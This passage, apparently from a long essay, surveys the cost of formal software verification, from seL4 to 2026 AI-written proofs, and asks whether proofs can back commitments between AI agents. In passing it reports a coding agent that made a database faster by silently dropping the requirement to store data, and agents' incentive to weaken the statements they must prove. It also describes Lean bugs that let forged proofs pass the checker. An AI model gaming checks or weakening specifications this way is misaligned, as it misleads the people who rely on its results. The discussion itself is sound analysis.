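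The ratio also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Some programs for sorting a list are much longer than others, yet all of them can meet the same specification, so Heiser includes the size of the specification in the comparison.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 34 |
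| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

By the measure in the last column, CertiKOS needed twice as much proof as seL4, although CertiKOS has a lower proof-to-code ratio. seL4 has by far the longest specification, which Heiser takes as a sign that it is the most complex of these systems.

The teams behind seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM used interactive proof assistants, in which a person guides the proof step by step. Ironclad's team used a tool that passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. Heiser roughly estimates from the data that such tools, when they work, reduce the effort by perhaps a factor of five. But he considers them very limited in the complexity of the specifications they can handle, and wrote in 2025 that they would not be able to verify a system like seL4 any time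 soon.

### Why larger systems cost disproportionately more

A ratio of two sizes is useful only if they grow in proportion, and proofs seem to grow faster than the statements they prove. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. The proofs of these lemmas totaled about 215,000 lines. They found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the number of different definitions used in the statement it proved.

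Most of the work of proving things about a kernel goes into invariants, which are facts that every operation must preserve. For example, every reference that the kernel might still use must point to an object of the expected type. The seL4 team spent 8 person-years on the first half of its proof, and 80% of that time went into invariants. Because a proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant, a program with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 arguments, and one with 20 of each needs 400.

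The consequences for a larger system are severe. Suppose the rule holds for a whole system, with the size of the specification as the measure:

> lines of proof = c × (lines of specification)²

seL4 has 165,000 lines of proof and 4,900 lines of specification, so c is about 0.0069. At that value, a specification ten times as long, with 49,000 lines, would need a hundred times as much proof, about 16.5 million lines. If proof grew in proportion to the specification, it would need 1.65 million lines.

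Staples, Jeffery and colleagues found in *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) that effort rises in proportion to proof length in nine projects connected with seL4. At the rate of the original kernel proof, 16.5 million lines of proof would take about 1,100 person-years. The verified program would still be fairly small: code and specification grow roughly in proportion within seL4, so a specification of 49,000 lines might correspond to about 85,000 lines of code.

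These numbers give a rough picture of the problem but should not be used as a forecast, because c varies widely between systems. With seL4's value of c, we would predict 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which is close to the actual 24,000, but 13,000 for CertiKOS, which has 95,000, and 84,000 for Ironclad, which has 33,000. The 49,000-line specification would need about 6.5 million lines of proof with Ironclad's value of c and about 116 million with CertiKOS's.

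The evidence for the law itself is also thinner than 15,018 lemmas might suggest, because they come from only six bodies of proof, four of them parts of seL4, and c varied widely among them. The pattern was clear only after the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports a later study of around 200 entries in an archive of Isabelle proofs, in which the law fitted only about 50 well. Those 50 were mostly about software, which is some support for using the law here. The calculation above also assumes that the size of lemmas tracks the size of a whole specification, which the same paper says nobody has yet shown.

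### Splitting a system into parts

If proof effort grows with the square of specification size, dividing a system into independent modules should greatly reduce it. In Heiser's simplified calculation, proving a system with a specification of length S takes about cS² effort. Dividing the system equally into k modules gives k proofs that each take c(S/k)², for a total of cS²/k. For the 49,000-line specification, the undivided system would need 16.5 million lines of proof, while ten modules of 4,900 lines would need about 165,000 each, or 1.65 million in total.

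The real saving would be smaller. Modules are rarely of equal size, and their specifications add up to more than the specification of the whole, because each has to describe what its module requires from the others. Somebody must also prove that the modules work correctly together.

seL4 resists this treatment. Heiser jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left over once someone has taken all the easy parts out of a kernel. Almost everything in it depends on almost everything else, so much of the proof concerns invariants that span the whole kernel. Heiser adds that every supposedly simpler or more modular rival had given up some generality or some speed. It is easier to divide the work among people. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) describe a method that let several team members work largely independently on a seL4 proof of about 100,000 lines, but this saves calendar time and leaves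 the amount of proof unchanged.

Code that sits above the kernel is usually easier to divide. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser reports on BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory. Two of its functions, totalling 500 lines of code, needed 7,500 lines of proof. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser credits both the modular design and Cogent, a programming language that produces C code along with a proof that the C code matches the Cogent source. But the sample is tiny, and if effort grows with the square of size, small pieces of code will need less effort per line however they are designed.

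A developer can save much more by leaving most of the system unproved. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks, A or B, and must never let information pass between them. Ordinary Linux systems, each about a million lines long, handle the network traffic. A manager program of about 2,000 lines starts them, and the seL4 kernel keeps them apart. When the user switches from A to B, the manager shuts down the Linux system that was connected to A, clears the network cards and starts a fresh one for B. Only the manager and the kernel have to be correct, even if the Linux systems are hostile. Klein presented this partly as a plan, and several links in the proof had not yet been built.

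Engineers have since tried a similar design on an autonomous Boeing helicopter. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, professional attackers were given full control of an onboard Linux system but could not break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft. The same team had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles. The test is good evidence that a small amount of proved code can contain a large amount of unproved code, though it does not prove that the helicopter is secure. In an agent, the language model would take the place of Linux and the proved layer that of the manager.

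### What happens to a proof when the code changes

When code changes, any proof step that relied on the old code may fail, and so may every later step that relied on that one. In *QED at Large*, a survey of the field, Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues (2020) note that proof projects have grown as large as big software projects and now face similar maintenance problems. Klein and colleagues (2014) describe how much effort several changes to seL4 took.

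| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day of coding | 2 to 3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months; 12% of the prototype's code changed and 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

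The last change was small, but repairing the proof afterward took 17% as much effort as the original proof. In seL4, a program needs a capability, an unforgeable token, for everything it does. The new feature created a capability whenever a program received a message and destroyed it as soon as the program replied. The kernel can create and destroy capabilities safely only under strict conditions, which had so far applied in a few well-controlled places. The team now had to prove these conditions at many new points in the code. Some turned out to be false there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

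The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work a repair takes. The work depends on how many invariants the change disturbs, which nobody can easily tell in advance. On the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting it "a bit of a black art". Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists several questions about the amount of rework as unsolved. Verified code does avoid one of the most common reasons for changing ordinary software, because the team no longer has to fix bugs in it.

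The seL4 developers have nevertheless kept their proofs up to date for 17 years. Klein wrote in 2015 that the upkeep was significant work, but that the team did not doubt it could continue. By then the proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, put them at a million lines. These covered three processor architectures and several configurations of a kernel that had started with about 10,000 lines of C. The paper adds that a proof can also break when someone improves another part of it, or when a new version of the proof assistant comes out. Software now rechecks the proofs after every change and records which proof version matches each code version.

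Progress is still slow by the standards of the AI industry. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by several of seL4's verifiers, has been proving the kernel correct on AArch64, a widely used family of 64-bit processors. It announced functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026. The sequence took nearly two and a half years, although other teams had already proved the same properties for the kernel on another processor. Proofcraft was working on other seL4 proofs at the same time, so the elapsed time does not measure effort.

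New features can go unproved for even longer. In 2015 Klein listed better real-time support among the improvements the team wanted. Proofcraft did not finish the correctness proof for seL4's configuration for mixed real-time systems, such as those in cars, until June 2026, and then only for RISC-V processors. In the meantime, anyone who wanted the feature had to use an unproved version of the kernel.

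A proof can also restrict what a system may do. Until June 2026, seL4's confidentiality theorem applied only if each group of programs had a fixed share of the processor's time for as long as the system ran. This made the theorem hard to use in practice, since a program may need more time during startup than afterwards. Proofcraft had to change the kernel and extend the proof before developers could switch between several schedules.

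### What this means for an agent that meets new partners

An agent that makes the same promise to everyone needs only one proof, which each new partner can check. Each partner still has to examine the specification and the mathematical model of the programming language. Klein points out that this model is the same for every program in the language, so many partners can share the work of examining it.

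More proof work is needed when a partner wants a different promise. seL4's integrity proof took relatively little effort by the standards of the field, but it still required more than seven person-months, far longer than most business partners could wait. The developer can avoid much of this work by proving a general theorem in advance. seL4's security theorems hold for a wide range of access policies, which specify which programs may communicate. Each policy must meet certain conditions, and the proof assistant can check these for each new system. An agent's developer could likewise prove once that the agent never exceeds whatever spending limit is agreed, and each new partner would only have to supply a number.

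Changes to the agent are the greater problem. If the proof covered all of an agent's ordinary code, a day's work on a new feature could require a week of repairs to the proof, and a change to something central could require a year. A company that released a new version every few months would often be offering its partners a proof about a version it no longer ran. It could delay each release until it had updated the proof, but its competitors would have little reason to do the same.

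A separate layer of a few hundred lines avoids most of this, because its proof still holds however the model behind it changes. At the rate Heiser reports for BilbyFS, one person could verify a 500-line layer in less than four months. This estimate is based on only two functions in one file system, so the work could easily take several times longer, but a company whose agents handle large sums can afford even a year of one person's work.

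These costs are a much bigger problem for an agent like DupocBot, which has to find its own proof about each opponent. The seL4 team worked with the designers and could change the code whenever a step became too hard. An agent that meets a stranger's program can do neither, and it has to finish before the deal falls through. At these costs, nobody would attempt such a proof for a program even a tenth the size of seL4, so the approach depends on AI making proofs far cheaper and faster to write.

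## How far AI-written proofs have changed the cost

In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers and Theorem, a formal methods company, published about 180 million lines of machine-checked proof about ordinary open-source software. The seL4 proofs had reached about a million lines after more than a decade of work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that verification no longer needs the years of expert effort that made it impractical for most projects. The researchers' agents, built on Claude, worked on programs that other people had written without planning for proof.

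### From tests to theorems

The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that all 123 libraries in the study came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code this way. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some part of the library.

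A fuzz test implicitly specifies that no input should crash the program. Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted fuzz tests into formal statements about every input up to a size limit, and Claude proved them in Rocq. This avoided one of the slowest parts of verification, writing a new specification for each library.

Claude proved 239 fuzz-test entry points safe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem means that, for any input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a check that stops the program when something has gone wrong). The size limit is generous, since the number of possible inputs below it has more than 150 million digits.

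The other conditions are more restrictive. The theorems cover only single-threaded programs (ones that do one thing at a time) that are compiled for RISC-V processors and run on a mathematical model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it starts.

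Trying to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are a good sign that the theorems are substantive, because trying to prove a statement too weak to rule out real crashes would not have exposed them.

Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. This could be useful to agents that make commitments by submitting Python programs, since a proof about a program is of little use if the interpreter runs the program differently than the proof assumes. The evidence that the formal account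 matches real Python comes from testing. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the new interpreter and the standard one agreed 99.95% of the time, and the disagreements were known edge cases.

### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

One of the libraries, cJSON, reads JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. It is a good comparison for AI agents because a layer that checks an agent's payments would also have to read structured messages from an untrusted source. The proof is reportedly about 630,000 lines long for 391 lines of C, a ratio of roughly 1,600 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 for seL4.

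Only about a tenth of the proof concerns cJSON itself. The theorem covers the whole compiled program, which also contains C library functions for tasks such as managing memory and comparing text. So it makes more sense to compare the proof's length with the number of machine instructions. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, 630,000 lines would cover about 19,000 instructions. If a line of C compiles to about five instructions, cJSON's 391 lines account for about 2,000 of them, roughly the reported tenth.

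The same assumption gives a rough comparison with seL4.

| | seL4 | cJSON and the code compiled with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 165,000 | 630,000 |
| Proof per line of the named program's C | 19 | 1,600 |
| Proof per machine instruction (estimate) | 4 | 33 |

Claude's proof is therefore about eight times as long as seL4's for the same amount of machine code, rather than 80 times. It also proves less, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas Claude's shows that cJSON exits normally, which a version that misread every number could also do. However, the original seL4 proof covered only the C code and assumed the compiler was correct, while Claude's covers the compiled instructions.

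A proof's length matters less when no person has to write or read it. The programmer Langley argues in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is right, only the existence of the proof matters, with two exceptions. People need a proof to be well organised if they have to repair it after the code changes, and a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

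The 180 million lines are the sum of 239 separate results, most of them presumably about programs of modest size, so the total doesn't show how large a program Claude can handle. The effort needed to prove a program safe grows steeply with its size, so many small programs take less work than one large program of the same total length.

### Signal's encryption in four weeks

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder property in a single program. It describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal's machine code for AArch64 processors. Libsignal is the standard implementation of the encryption protocol that the messaging app Signal uses and many other services have adopted.

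A person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean, and a formal description of AArch64 defines what each machine instruction does. Other agents then look for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that readers have to trust, or about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement, gives a lower count of over three million lines.

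The agents proved four properties. Handshake secrecy means that outsiders cannot learn the secret two people set up when they first make contact. Authentication means that each side is talking to the person it thinks it is. Forward secrecy protects old messages if somebody steals today's keys, and post-compromise security means that a conversation can become safe again after the theft. These properties are much closer to a commitment between agents than "this program does not crash" is, because they concern what two parties can rely on even when a third tries to cheat them.

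Five people reportedly carried out the project in four weeks, or about 0.4 person-years. The first verification of seL4 took 20.5 person-years, including its tools. If the four weeks exclude the time DeepMind spent developing AlphaProof Code, the comparison favors the AI agents, but counting that time would probably not close so large a gap. *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article (Schock, 2026), reports that only about 1% of the code base needed human review.

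DeepMind also tested whether the system would detect a flaw. Its researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed, each in a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that the agents proved both altered versions insecure. A proof of insecurity is more useful to a suspicious partner than a failed search for a security proof, which could mean either that the program is faulty or that the prover is too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the researchers chose them.

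According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small test program that uses libsignal for sessions and messages between two people, not the whole library. The library code inside that program is unmodified, which makes the result much stronger than a proof about a simplified copy. A guarantee about the whole app, including its group chats, would require further proofs.

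### Where the agents fell short

These projects succeeded, but with a great deal of waste. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the Anthropic project. If that figure and the 180 million count the same kind of line, more than four-fifths of the output never reached the final proofs. The 123 libraries are also only some of those OSS-Fuzz tests, and they may be the easier ones.

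Other projects have not finished. In an experiment by Basis, AI agents reportedly wrote more than 90,000 lines in 14 days without completing a verified compiler. A compiler is hard to verify because the proof has to show that it preserves the meaning of every program it translates. The agents produced no usable theorem about the whole compiler, so a partner waiting for a guarantee would have had nothing to check.

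*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) reports steadier progress on a much larger program. CPython, which runs almost all Python code, consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large standard library. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent reviews each function before it counts as done. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, with 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

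That is 16% of CPython. At the same rate, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines, fewer than DeepMind's agents wrote in a month. The rest may be harder, because the agents have covered 35% of Python's built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core. The proofs are also about the Lean copies, and the only evidence that these match the C code comes from testing. The work has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

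Agents also have trouble working together on a long proof. Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, but in Anthropic's early attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to attempt next. Dozens of agents wrote the finished proof of 13 million lines in 11 days.

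If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a proof not much longer than this AI-written mathematical proof. The comparison is imperfect because agents tend to write far more lines than people would for the same result, and because mathematics differs from systems code, which has many invariants to preserve.

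### What became of a forecast from 2025

Heiser's forecast that automated tools would not verify a system like seL4 any time soon was about solvers, which search for a proof by fixed methods. Langley writes that a solver handles simple cases well, but that a slight change can make it run for hours with no sign of whether it will finish, and that experienced users learn to arrange all their code to suit it.

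Unlike a solver, a language model takes the place of the person using the proof assistant. It proposes a step, reads the error message and tries something else. It can also invent the intermediate facts that a long proof depends on, the work that took most of the seL4 team's time. Heiser's forecast may therefore still be right about solvers, but it is no longer much of a guide to automation in general. AI agents have since proved the theorem about xv6, a small but complete operating system, which is a closer test than either cJSON or Signal. A kernel with seL4's long specification and tightly connected parts would be a harder test.

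Companies that sell verification expect the trend to continue. Theorem's *lf-lean* compares the length of the tasks that AI can complete in verified and in ordinary software engineering, and concludes that verified work appears to be catching up. Theorem suggests that verification may even become the cheaper way to develop software at scale, because people cannot review all the code that AI now writes. Theorem has a commercial interest in this forecast, which covers all software development, including much that nobody knows how to specify.

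Engineers working on the Monad blockchain give a smaller estimate. In July 2025 they spent four person-weeks proving by hand that a new rule would always leave accounts with enough money to pay their fees. According to a guess in the article *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, agents could now do more than 95% of that work, which would leave about one day of human effort out of twenty. Most of that day would go to deciding what to prove, which matches the experience of the verification company Runtime Verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models now that proofs take less work.

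### Who pays for the proof

An agent's developer can now afford to prove a small commitment layer. The agents that wrote the Fermat proof produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output, including failed attempts, or some 460 for each line of the finished proof. At $25 per million tokens, that proof would have cost about $150,000, and by the same rough estimate a proof of 600,000 lines would cost about $7,000. The true figure would be higher, because providers also charge for the text a model reads, and systems code may need more attempts per line than mathematics. Even at ten times the price, the 600,000-line proof would cost less than a year of an engineer's salary in many countries.

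A 600,000-line proof would also arrive much sooner, in less than three days at the pace of DeepMind's agents and in about half a day at the pace of the Fermat project. The Basis experiment shows that neither pace is guaranteed. Still, a developer can now reasonably expect a layer of a few hundred lines to take days or weeks instead of months. The developer can also spread the cost over every partner the agent will ever have, so with a thousand partners, a $7,000 proof costs $7 for each.

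AI-written proofs help even more with updates. After less than 5% of seL4's code changed, repairing the proof once took a person-year. Langley suggests that, with enough automation, developers may need to worry much less about organising proofs for later repair. If an agent can write a new proof overnight, it hardly matters that the old one broke. This would answer much of the sceptics' objection about constant change, at least for the part of an agent that is code. But Anthropic and DeepMind published their proofs only in October and November 2026, too recently for anyone to have kept them current through a long series of releases.

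### How long the checker takes

The partner's share of the work has fallen much less. Checking one of the no-crash proofs reportedly takes between 30 minutes and several hours, which is negligible for a company choosing a supplier but too long for two agents trying to trade within seconds.

Agents can mostly avoid the wait by checking in advance. If a buyer's agent deals with 50 sellers and each updates its layer once a month, the agent would have 50 proofs to check every month. At three hours each, that is 150 hours of computing, which one machine could do in under a week. The buyer could make only small purchases from a new seller until the checker has finished.

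The buyer could also rely on somebody else's check. A trade association, for example, could publish a list of proofs that have passed. The buyer would then have to trust the association, and proofs are attractive between strangers partly because they require less trust. Making the proofs public would reduce this drawback, because anyone who doubts the list could run the checker, and a single failed check would expose a false entry.

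The seller can also reduce the delay by shortening the proof. If a thousand partners check the same proof, cutting an hour from each check saves a thousand hours of computing, which justifies more work on shortening it. Agents that stop at the first proof they find have no reason to do this work unless their developers ask for it. The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how large the gain may be. It still took nearly four hours to check with several programs, so the number of lines is evidently a poor guide to checking time.

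Langley's warning about memory also matters between rivals, because a hostile agent could send a valid-looking proof built to exhaust the checker and tie up the other side's machines. A careful agent would therefore set a time and memory limit and refuse any proof that exceeds it. This new kind of proof budget, on checking instead of searching, will exclude some honest partners whose proofs are too long.

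### What partners can share

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) treats building the checker and the mathematical model of the machine as work done only once, and partners can share both. Judging by the cJSON figures, they might be able to share the proofs too. If nine-tenths of the 630,000 lines of proof concern supporting code, a second program that used the same code might need only about 63,000 new lines.

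That saving is hard to achieve for machine code. A compiler may put the same library function at a different address in each program, or merge it with the code around it, and a proof about exact instructions may no longer apply. Proofs that hold wherever the compiler places a function would be easier to reuse. Developers could also agree on one compiled layer, with a general theorem that covers every setting, such as the spending limit.

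Changing the machine takes more work than changing the limit. In mid-September 2026, Leip's team at the security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to prove properties of programs on x86, the processor type in most servers and desktop computers. The programs used glibc, the usual C library on Linux, instead of the simpler musl library in Anthropic and Theorem's study. A plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the musl version for RISC-V and 316 in the version glibc selected for the team's processor.

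By the end of October, the team had a proof that covered a complete run of such a program. Six weeks is fast, but the theorem applies only to the processor model in the team's test machine, and it doesn't rule out a crash during start-up. A company that rents computing power may not know in advance which processor its agent will run on, so it would need a theorem that covers all the likely ones or a separate proof for each.

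The largest change may be for agents that want to prove something about a stranger's code without help. DupocBot has to do this, and the effort required used to make it hopeless for any program of realistic size. Claude and DeepMind's agents have now proved useful facts about compiled code whose programmers never planned for it, but those programmers weren't trying to obstruct them. A seller with something to hide could deliberately write code that is hard to analyse, and a buyer that spent days searching for a proof before giving up would still lose the deal.

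## Whether a proved property captures the commitment

A seller can write clear code, prove a true theorem about it, and still mislead a buyer by choosing a theorem that leaves out what the buyer cares about. The difference between what someone has proved and what people wanted to be true is called the specification gap, and it exists even for very simple programs.

### Closing the gap in a sorting function

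Heiser's sorting example on microkerneldude, discussed earlier with proof-to-code ratios, also shows how such a gap closes. In this table, A is the list the function receives and R is the list it returns. Each row adds one condition to those above it and gives a wrong program that would still satisfy them all.

| Condition added | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| R is a list of whole numbers | Always return an empty list |
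| R is as long as A | Return A unchanged |
| R is in increasing order | Return 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| Every number in R occurs in A | Return the smallest number in A over and over |
| Each number occurs equally often in R and A | None |

In symbols, the last condition is count(v, R) = count(v, A) for every whole number v. Heiser states it only in words, expecting to make a mistake in a more formal version.

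Together, the five conditions allow only one list R for each A, so whoever wrote the specification knows that it fully determines the list the function returns. The conditions don't cover anything else about the program, so one that sorted correctly but took a year, or that also sent the list to a competitor, would meet all five.

A commitment is harder to specify because it usually allows many acceptable outcomes. For example, a supplier may be allowed to deliver on Tuesday or Wednesday, in one box or two. Whoever writes the specification therefore has no simple way to tell whether it still has gaps.

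### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several machines keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if messages get lost or a machine crashes. The protocols for doing this are hard to program. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, which the proofs covered. By contrast, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

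| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out one request twice would pass |
| Tools around the checker | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Verdi allowed the hidden commands because its server separated commands with line breaks and did not check for line breaks inside a client's data. A similar fault in a layer that controls an agent's payments could turn one approved payment into two. The connecting code, specification and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so a careful buyer could test them thoroughly.

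The IronFleet case most resembles a contract dispute. A network sometimes delivers the same message twice, and IronFleet's code discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They had promised "linearizability", a standard technical term, which they understood not to include carrying out each request exactly once. Both sides were experts with no reason to deceive each other, yet they disagreed about what the term required.

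Tests of compilers gave similar results. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years running randomly generated programs through C compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Fonseca and colleagues note that 11 of the bugs were in CompCert, the verified compiler. These were in parts that the proof did not cover, and none were in the verified stages that optimise the code. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), by early 2011 the testers could no longer make the development version of CompCert mistranslate anything, despite using about six years of processor time.

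*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test, run in 2026, on code that AI agents had both written and proved. Ten agents had built lean-zip, which compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A Claude agent that did not know the code was verified ran 105 million tests on it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

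One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. This code used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other was in the trusted base, in the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve space for n bytes, this code added 24 to n. When n was the largest number the machine could store, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved. The April release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix.

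The lean-zip theorem also illustrates the specification gap, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. lean-zip does compress, and its proofs cover other parts of the file format, but a buyer who saw only this theorem could not be sure of getting smaller files.

AI agents can find such gaps without intending to deceive. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed the tests but was useless.

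These cases give good reason to trust what a proof covers. They give less reason to trust everything else, especially since the programmers in them weren't trying to cheat anyone, and a dishonest programmer would put the fault outside what the proof covers.

### How much people still have to read

Someone has to read the parts that the checker accepts as given. In the Signal proofs, Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 26,000 such lines, three times the length of the C code in the original seL4 kernel. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

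Partners could share the work of checking the description of the processor, and the specification of a small commitment layer would be far shorter than Signal's. But each new kind of promise needs some new text, and reviewers have to notice omissions as well as errors. The IronFleet omission was not obvious at first even to Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for such problems.

### When AI writes the specification

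AI could also write the specifications, but so far it has been much worse at this than at writing proofs. In Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, an agent must write a Lean version of a Python program, with tests, specifications and theorems. The benchmark then compares the agent's theorems with a human-reviewed reference set. OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) always produced files that compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the reference set. No agent covered more than 16%.

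A weak specification can miss an unsafe function, as one pair of tasks shows. The function copies data into a block of memory, and the safe version rejects data that won't fit. An unsafe version that rejects data only when the block has no room at all passes every unit test. The theorem "if the copy succeeds, the data was no longer than the block" rules out this version, but an agent that only restates what the function returns will never write that theorem.

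These scores are rough because a language model estimated the coverage, and an audit of a similar automated judge found that its scores correlated only about 0.61 with human ratings. Both companies have also released much stronger models since. Still, the agents' files always compiled and they scored only 10%, which suggests that skill with the formal language is not enough to produce the right theorems.

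Tolmach and Klaus, who argue that specification is now the bottleneck, cite several other studies with similar results. In one, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, language models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems that were almost perfect in syntax but scored only about 46% for matching the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the data store Etcd implements the Raft protocol, it returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the Raft paper. An agent that described itself this way could prove many true properties of a program it was not running.

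A mistranslation can also make a false statement provable. Researchers gave an AI system the following deliberately wrong step, in which the right answer is 45:

> If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The system translated the false step into Lean but added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds, and an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The false step therefore became a valid theorem. The researchers found such silent changes in all the specially trained translation systems they tested.

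One safeguard is to compare an AI's specification with one that people already trust. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 161 programming problems, each with a reference specification that the AI cannot see. Two agents drafting a new agreement have no such reference. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. An agent that negotiates for its owner has the same incentive whenever a weaker promise is easier to keep.

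### Forged proofs

A dishonest author could also leave the specification alone and forge the proof. For example, Trail of Bits found a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relies on a bug in Lean. Lean can evaluate an expression by its own logical rules or by running compiled code. For one unusual slice of text, one method returned an empty string and the other returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty string was not empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The researchers came across the bug while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code.

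A careful reader could have detected that forgery. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this one included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. A buyer's agent could automatically reject any proof that relies on an unfamiliar axiom.

A forged proof published in July 2026 had no such giveaway. It claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Lean's kernel accepted the supposed disproof and reported that it depended on no axioms. The same bug could make the kernel accept a proof of 0 = 1, or of any safety property that a buyer required.

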